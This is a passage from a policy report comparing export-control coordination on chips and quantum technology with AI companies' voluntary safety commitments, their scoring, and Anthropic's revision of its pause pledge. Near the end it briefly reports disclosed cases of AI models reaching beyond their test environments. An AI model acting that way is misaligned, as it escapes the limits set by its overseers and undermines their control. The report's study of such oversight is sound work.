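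On 6 September 2024, the United States got around the veto when BIS introduced worldwide controls on quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, a new generation of transistor technology, and 3D printers for metal parts. BIS based these controls on "plurilateral" coordination, in which a group of allies adopts similar controls outside any regime, as Covington's *US implements plurilateral export controls framework and additional controls* (2024) explains.

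The rule gives other governments a reason to match it. A country adopts its own controls on the items. If BIS judges those controls equivalent, it adds the country to a published table, and American exporters can ship those items there without a licence. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS issues new advanced tech controls including for quantum chips* (2024) notes that the table lists countries item by item, so a government can qualify for one technology and not another. Licence-free trade is an outside reward, the *m* in the decision rule. The arrangement also lets one government judge whether the others have followed through, which nobody can do in Wassenaar.

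The reward can't explain all the uptake. Several countries had already announced or introduced their own controls on quantum and chipmaking items when the Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule. They may have known the exception was coming, or acted because they shared the security concern. *Sweeping changes in US export controls*, by the law firm Dorsey, reports that the United States also planned to seek the items' addition to a multilateral list later. If that list were Wassenaar's, adding them would require Russia's consent.

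The EU followed on 8 September 2025, when the Commission adopted a new list that included items EU member states had endorsed but the regimes had not unanimously agreed on. Parliament and the member states had two months to object. The Commission published the list on 14 November, and it took effect the next day, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the 2022 invasion.

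The smaller groups succeeded mainly at agreeing on what to control, the stage where Wassenaar was stuck. They were not obviously faster once they had agreed. The EU needed about a year to adopt the intrusion-software entries from 2013, and more than three years passed between the start of the Russian blockade and the common EU list. Leaving out a hostile member also doesn't prevent it from selling what the others restrict. That is a minor problem for advanced chip equipment, which Russia doesn't supply in any quantity, but it could matter a lot for a product that Russia makes well.

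### American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools are easier for a small group of countries to control, because companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced machines. The Dutch firm ASML is the dominant maker of lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. It is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, its most advanced type. Its immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are a generation older but can still make fairly advanced chips.

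| Government | Controls took effect | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022 | Tools, parts and American technical support for advanced chip production in China, as well as some finished chips |
| Japan | July 2023 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with no country named as the target |
| Netherlands | September 2023 | The more advanced immersion DUV machines and some other tools, with no country named |

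Japan and the Netherlands introduced export controls within a year of the United States, but with different rules. They required licences for chipmaking equipment leaving their own territory and left officials to decide on each sale. The US rules also restricted what American citizens could do for Chinese chip plants, and could cover foreign machines that contained American technology. In late 2023 the US used its power over foreign machines to restrict two older ASML models. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought the same models under its own licensing, so Dutch officials again decided on those sales.

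In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed going further with the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China and support for those already there. The act would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they didn't, the US would impose its own restrictions on their companies' equipment.

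Dutch ministers travelled to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the MATCH Act, a US bill to restrict ASML's exports (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government rejected the bill, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

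On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the Commission, France and Germany to stop the US bill that would restrict ASML. If it passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites Reuters and Bloomberg for these statements. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), in the state-run People's Daily Online, reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten then called the bill "extremely unwise". Both outlets have an interest in emphasising a quarrel between the US and its allies, but Western reports describe the same Dutch position. The bill was still a proposal in early December.

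#### Why the Netherlands stopped where it did

A lack of capacity doesn't explain the Dutch position, since the government had already written two rounds of controls and run a licensing system for them. A policy paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about US allies more broadly. They often have no equivalent of the American rules that cover foreign-made products or named foreign companies, but they can generally introduce some controls on chips and chipmaking equipment that no regime covers. Missing legal powers therefore can't be the only reason for their differences with Washington. The paper adds that willingness and enforcement staff also matter. A government may be able to publish a control list but have too few inspectors to catch a company that ships controlled parts through another country.

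American pressure seems to have influenced the Netherlands, as it did some allies in the dispute over Huawei, but it is hard to say how much because Dutch officials may also have had their own concerns about China's use of advanced chips. The 2024 change suggests that the Dutch government also wanted to regain some control. The United States was already restricting the two ASML models, so a Dutch licence requirement cost ASML little extra. The MATCH Act would put the Netherlands in a similar position, but with far more of ASML's business at stake.

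The risk of losing sales to a rival, r, is close to zero for now for ASML's most advanced machines. It is higher for immersion DUV machines, because the Japanese company Nikon also sells them and Chinese firms are trying to build them. A joint control would keep Nikon from taking ASML's sales, but not the Chinese firms, which would gain customers at home if ASML could no longer sell or service its machines in China. American toolmakers complain that they are at a disadvantage when their own government restricts sales that allies still allow. Requiring the allies to match US controls would remove that disadvantage, but ASML would lose sales.

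Commercial loss is probably the main reason why several allies matched controls on quantum computers while the Dutch government is resisting controls on DUV machines. Few companies sell quantum computers yet, but ASML already sells DUV machines to China. Downs and colleagues would expect uptake to fall as a measure becomes more expensive. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commercial loss, because the United States offered allies easier trade for matching the quantum controls and threatened to override them on the DUV controls.

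## Scoring studies: how far AI companies have carried out their safety commitments

AI companies signed safety commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, but nobody was assigned to check whether they kept them. Members of an export-control regime, by comparison, at least report some of their sales to one another. University researchers and nonprofit groups have tried to check the AI companies' commitments, mostly using documents that the companies publish themselves. The leading developers usually score highest, but the scores reflect what companies write and disclose more than what they do.

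### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises. The table also shows the average score Wang and colleagues gave each one after checking the evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

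| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
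| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Help with problems such as disease and climate change, and educate the public about AI | 35% |

The White House said the companies had chosen to act "immediately", but the text of the commitments set no dates. The text was also unclear about which models it covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company some way behind its rivals might never have built a model that qualified. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Only the commitment to publish models' capabilities and limits required companies to make anything public.

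The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

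Outsiders therefore knew what document to look for and when to expect it. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text doesn't specify who decides whether a model has crossed one.

### How the White House scores work

Wang and colleagues based each of their 30 indicators on a passage in the White House text. They turned the promise to protect model weights, for example, into three indicators. One is whether the company has an "insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal the weights.

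The researchers collected each company's policies, blog posts and technical reports, and used an AI search tool to find more documents. Two of them then separately scored every company, giving a source and quotation for each decision. The whole team discussed any disagreements.

Anthropic gets a 1 for this indicator because, according to its safety policy, it has an insider risk programme. Amazon gets a 0 because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models. Anthropic gets a 0 on the indicator for limiting access to model weights to staff who need it, because its policy discusses tools for managing access but doesn't specifically say that they restrict access to the weights. The researchers didn't visit either company, so Amazon may have a better insider risk programme than Anthropic.

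The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 percent. Two people who each answered yes at random about half the time would agree on about 50 percent, so the scorers did only moderately better than chance. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean blocking abusive images or supervising how young people use a chatbot.

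### Which companies scored well

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). The average score was 53 percent.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
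| Other signers | 10 | 41% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Its six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. They were also six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, so the effects of membership and early signing are hard to separate. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for companies that signed in September. This suggests that signing early mattered less than being a leading developer, though one company isn't much evidence.

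The scoring method explains part of the association between forum membership and higher scores. Two of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies, and the researchers awarded those points largely for belonging to the forum. Without these two indicators, the gap between members and other signers shrinks only from about 34 to about 30 percentage points.

Several other things could explain the gap. The White House wrote its first text for companies at the frontier, and some promises made little sense for firms further back, such as protecting model weights at a company that mostly doesn't build models. Leading developers also employ more people to write public reports. Wang and colleagues think the first signers' practices fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the results can't show whether signing changed their behavior.

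Apple, which came last, had only about five months between signing and the end of the scoring period. It was also at a disadvantage in the scoring for marking AI-generated content, because companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points, while Apple made such models and received none. A company that made no audio or image models and did nothing to carry out any of the commitments would have scored 13 percent, the same as Apple.

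### The promises companies kept least

Companies scored lowest, on average, on protecting model weights. The average is 17 percent in the study's abstract but 23 percent in its tables. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points in the tables but none in the text. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

Secrecy could explain much of this, but it is a poor explanation for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Companies averaged 34 percent on that commitment, and eight scored zero.

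Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every type of risk in the White House text. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic had asked 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a model, but the researchers decided that this collected people's views without teaching them about the technology.

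### Who has published a safety framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signers had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models. Of the other eight, six had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The table shows all 20 signers, including the four that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says joined after the summit. Several signers are private and don't publish comparable accounts, so the table uses type of organisation as a rough guide to size. It uses selection for the 2026 AI Safety Index as a guide to closeness to the frontier, because companies were chosen for the index partly by how their models ranked in April 2026.

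| Signer | Home | Type | In the 2026 index | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | Large established company | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | AI specialist | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Large established company | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | US | AI specialist | No | Yes |
| Meta | US | Large established company | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Large established company | No | Yes |
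| Nvidia | US | Large established company | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | AI specialist | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | US | AI specialist | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | US | Large established company | No | Partial |
| Inflection AI | US | AI specialist | No | No |
| Cohere | Canada | AI specialist | No | Yes |
| Naver | South Korea | Large established company | No | Yes |
| Samsung | South Korea | Large established company | No | Partial |
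| G42 | UAE | Technology group | No | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | State research institute | No | No |
| Mistral AI | France | AI specialist | Yes | No |
| 01.AI | China | AI specialist | No | No |
| Minimax | China | AI specialist | No | No |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | AI specialist | Yes | No |

Nine of the 11 American signers had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 25. The other two differences are too small to mean much. Six of the eight large established companies had published a framework, compared with five of the ten AI specialists. Five of the seven companies in the index had published one, compared with seven of the 13 outside it.

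None of the three Chinese signers had published one. They may see less need for a voluntary document because China already has binding rules on AI services, including a duty to remove and report unlawful content. But those rules mostly don't cover the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address. Mistral, which had also published nothing, is based in the EU and has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

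No newer count of all 20 signers seems to exist. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, checked seven of them up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework, more than a year after the deadline. The total has therefore risen above 12 only if at least one of the other six signers without a framework at the earlier count has since published one.

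Any new American framework would also be weaker evidence of voluntary action, because a California law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow one since January 2026. The law defines these developers as firms with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. All 12 frameworks on METR's list appeared before the requirement took effect, though some companies may have expected it.

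### What the frameworks commit companies to

A published framework may commit a company to very little. In results from March 2026, a team of evaluators scored the text of all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and assigning responsibility for decisions.

One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or as economic damage from a cyberattack. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0 percent, one that covers it partly might get 25 or 50 percent, and an exemplary one gets 100 percent. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider".

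Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the evaluators took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed severe risks for decades. The evaluators describe the benchmark as aspirational, so 34 percent is not equivalent to a failing grade.

The evaluators took the highest score any company had reached on each criterion and combined these into one hypothetical framework, which scored 54 percent, three times the median company's score. Suppose one firm gets 50 percent for its thresholds and 10 percent for outside audits, while another gets the reverse. Each averages 30 percent, but a firm that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 50. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying what other companies already do.

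Combining the companies' frameworks works best for governance, where the combined framework scores 75 percent and the median company scores 20 percent. Even the combined framework scores only 39 percent in risk analysis, which suggests that the industry hasn't yet worked out how to set measurable limits. No company scored above 10 percent for having a process to discover new kinds of risk.

The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's are based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, but the company had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

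### Expert grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on more than their written policies. For the Summer 2026 edition of its scorecard, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety tests, current harms, and whistleblower protection, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. A company's overall grade is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

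The table compares the results with the two earlier sets of scores. A dash means that the evaluators did not cover the company.

| Company | White House commitments | Framework text | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
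| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| Z.ai | – | No framework | 0.88 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | No framework | 0.33 (F) |

The index also graded two Chinese companies that hadn't signed in Seoul, Alibaba Cloud (0.87, D-) and DeepSeek (0.47, F). Z.ai had signed, but its score was almost the same as Alibaba's.

OpenAI and Anthropic take the first two places on every measure. The order below them depends on what the evaluators counted. Meta's framework scores slightly above Google's because it describes threats more concretely, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index ranks Google well above Meta because it also covers research, testing and each company's record. G42's framework has the third-highest score, but the index doesn't include the company.

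The highest scores changed little between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, and the Summer 2026 edition. Anthropic's score fell from 2.67 to 2.66. OpenAI's fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade in the table from C+ to C, although the grade is still C+ in the text of the index. The lower scores changed more. Meta's rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47.

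Changes in method may explain some of this. The panel had gained a member, and the Future of Life Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, which left the panel with less evidence in its favour. But companies had changed their policies too. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. The Summer 2026 edition was still the latest on the institute's website in early December.

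### Why a low score may mean secrecy

These evaluations measure different things. METR's count measures adoption by whether a document exists, and the framework scores measure it by the document's quality. Wang and colleagues counted public evidence of action as well as policy, so their scores mix adoption with implementation. The index combines all of these with some evidence of harm.

Scores that depend on disclosure can rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one firm meets 24 of the 30 White House indicators but publishes evidence for only 12, so it scores 40 percent. A rival that meets 15 and publishes evidence for all 15 scores 50 percent, though it has done less.

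Adobe, for example, said it red-teams its image generator internally but didn't say which risks the testing covers, so it got no point. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade companies on how much they spend to protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The auditors due under the 2026 White House accord might be able to check this, if their work covers it and the results become public.

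### Why a high score may not mean safety

Scores can also overstate what companies do, which is at least as serious an error as understating it. The evaluators of the 12 frameworks assumed that companies do what they have written, but they don't always. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company can also earn points for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to stop anything.

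Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. OpenAI had the broadest safety testing in the index, but it told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Those tests would come too late to prevent any harm from the staff's earlier use of the model.

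Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to trust a company's account. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. Open models, which anyone can download, did worst.

A model's behaviour in a test can't show whether thieves could steal its weights, or whether managers would cancel a profitable release after a bad result.

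### The companies' side

Half of the 16 White House signers have given their own accounts of how they meet the commitments. Wang and colleagues found some of these accounts too generous. Meta, for example, said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing its models' capabilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was public. Salesforce pointed to its reward scheme for people who report security flaws, but didn't say that it covered AI systems. Both disputes come partly from the White House text, which doesn't say what evidence would be enough. Anthropic went further than most signers by publishing a page that lists what it has done to meet each commitment.

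In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. It found progress on red-teaming and marking AI-generated content, but less on information sharing and public reporting. These findings broadly agree with the later scores, though red-teaming looks weaker once the nine other signers are included.

Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index answered its survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of the policies and safeguards in them are in operation. Anthropic's listing, at least, is based on the company's own answer. The panel gave Anthropic's framework a B- and Meta's a C-. These grades are compatible with the listings, since a company can fully implement a policy whose requirements are too weak.

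### The evaluators' interests

The evaluators have views and interests of their own. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and several members of its panel have publicly warned about catastrophic risks. One indicator in the index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer that disagrees with the institute could lose marks on both without being any less safe. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and the panel decides how much they count.

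The institute grades written frameworks using indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also advises companies. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, says that SaferAI, which he founded, co-wrote G42's framework. The index doesn't grade G42, but the team that scored the 12 frameworks disclosed that its own organisation had also helped with G42's. A company helped by people who later score it will probably cover the right subjects, so G42's third place may partly reflect familiarity with the criteria. METR also offers to help companies write frameworks, though its list records only whether they have published one.

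Wang and colleagues modelled their method on an earlier index of transparency in AI, and they argue for more public disclosure, so it is natural that they give a zero where a company discloses nothing. They released every score with its justification, which lets readers who disagree recalculate the results. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the panel disagreed.

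## Commitments over time: how AI companies kept, revised or dropped them

Most scores for AI companies cover a single point in time, so they can't show what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic is the easiest company to follow over time because it posts every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, it dropped the policy's best-known promise, to stop building more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough.

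### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic introduced the policy in September 2023 as a public commitment that would "evolve over time" (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to British government proposals, describes the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

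Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, covered what Anthropic would do if a model needed stronger security that wasn't ready yet. If another model in training turned out to be at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that security. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

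Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will put in place regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. The company wrote of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | When it could go ahead anyway |
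|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It can build models faster than it can meet its own safety requirements | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A model in training needs stronger security that isn't ready | A rival reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It has a clear lead but can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker | In any other situation |

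The exception had therefore grown well before 2026, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new conditions are also hard to meet, because a single rival with weak safeguards releases Anthropic from its duty to delay, even if its other rivals have strong ones. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and how careful its rivals are.

The company did not lower its existing safeguards. In April 2026 it added a sentence confirming that it can pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The sentence did not create a commitment, because the company, like any other, was already free to pause.

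### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't control the overall risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In the terms used earlier for export controls, it expects rivals to replace most of what it withholds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

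Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. The company said it had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence of danger to persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous evidence persuades few people. It also found that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.

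The old policy was also about to become harder to follow. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would then need to protect its models against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or limiting the company's products just as severely. He also thought the policy distorted risk assessment by giving staff a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could bring very burdensome duties.

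Karnofsky's account differs in emphasis from Anthropic's official one. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, which suggests it would return to stronger commitments if others joined. Karnofsky thinks a slowdown might make sense if the whole industry behaved similarly, but he considers that implausible and doesn't see coordination as a key purpose of such policies. If his view prevails inside the company, the promises that depend on what rivals do may never take effect.

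### The critics' reasons

Many critics accept that Anthropic's old promise was unworkable but object that people had relied on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One senior employee had publicly scolded a sceptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should still be held accountable for breaking a promise that had won it support.

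Karnofsky partly agrees. He notes that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that the policy was binding. Both sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much weight a "commitment" should carry when its author can rewrite it.

Breaking a promise also makes later ones less believable. Mowshowitz expects other companies to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. But OpenAI had already written a similar exception into the April 2025 version of its safety framework, which said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two leading companies had made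 their safeguards depend on their rivals' behaviour before Anthropic dropped the pause.

Williams and Freund are fairly positive about the change overall. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an open revision to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, in which Anthropic has to explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Their main objection is that the company still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress. It could have added modest but firm promises, such as a minimum budget for safety work.

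Anthropic's early progress shows the problem with self-set goals. By April 2026 it had met two of them, by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making a model secure, though the company did replace the research goal with more detailed ones. Later that month it strengthened its oversight, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, can now request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

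#### November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

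One signer, Max Tegmark, leads the Future of Life Institute, whose 2026 index ranked Anthropic first. That ranking is compatible with the criticism, because Anthropic's grade was only a C+. The number of signatures shows how widely people share the criticism, but it isn't separate evidence about what the company does.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. METR, which had seen internal data, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's public assessment lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers. An outside reviewer was able to contradict the company in public, but without that evidence readers can't fully check who is right.

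### A commitment Anthropic kept

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model could help amateurs produce chemical or biological weapons. Its policy therefore required a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which the company put in place. These safeguards include programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, as well as stronger protection for model weights.

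This took work from many parts of the company. According to Karnofsky, staff had to build the filters into every product, keep them running cheaply and get partners who resell the models to use them. Customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests, and some asked for exemptions. The company had also estimated that adequate security would require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the policy. He has a stake in the matter, but few people outside a company could make that comparison. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

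Anthropic met the commitment partly by narrowing it slightly beforehand. On 14 May 2025 it revised a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Karnofsky thinks protecting the weights from skilled, authorised employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

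Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when Anthropic reported four lapses in following its first policy. In one, it finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The delay was trivial, and outsiders probably wouldn't have learned of it if the company hadn't disclosed it.

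Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, and it dropped the promises it expected to be far more expensive. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern. But Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking its old promise, so nobody knows which it would have done.

### A late disclosure by Google

Google's White House commitments included publishing a report on each significant new model. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, to the public without such a report. It published a short model card about three weeks later, on 16 April, and more detail after that.

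Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Sixty British members of parliament later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. The companies had never agreed how soon a report must follow a release, or whether an "experimental" version counted as a release. Chayes and Chayes would call this an unclear rule. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation, because Google had plenty of staff and had published such reports before. A public trial also exposes people to the same model, whatever the company calls it.

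### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest voluntary framework does address some of these gaps. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and the president of OpenAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

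- technical controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which models had reached beyond their test environments, so the promise partly covered behavior that had already occurred.

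The accord has no penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. That is weaker than Wassenaar's politically binding decisions, because governments can complain to each other through diplomatic channels and AI companies have no equivalent. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which is a fairly weak threat of regulation.

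The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and should announce by then how it will introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then.

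These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. But most of the early milestones concern hiring, planning and meetings, and a company could meet all of them without changing how it trains or releases a model. As the term is used for other frameworks, they mainly measure adoption. The standards due in January could matter more, depending on how demanding they are and whether outsiders can read them. No deadline had passed by 6 December, when Stan listed the commitments.

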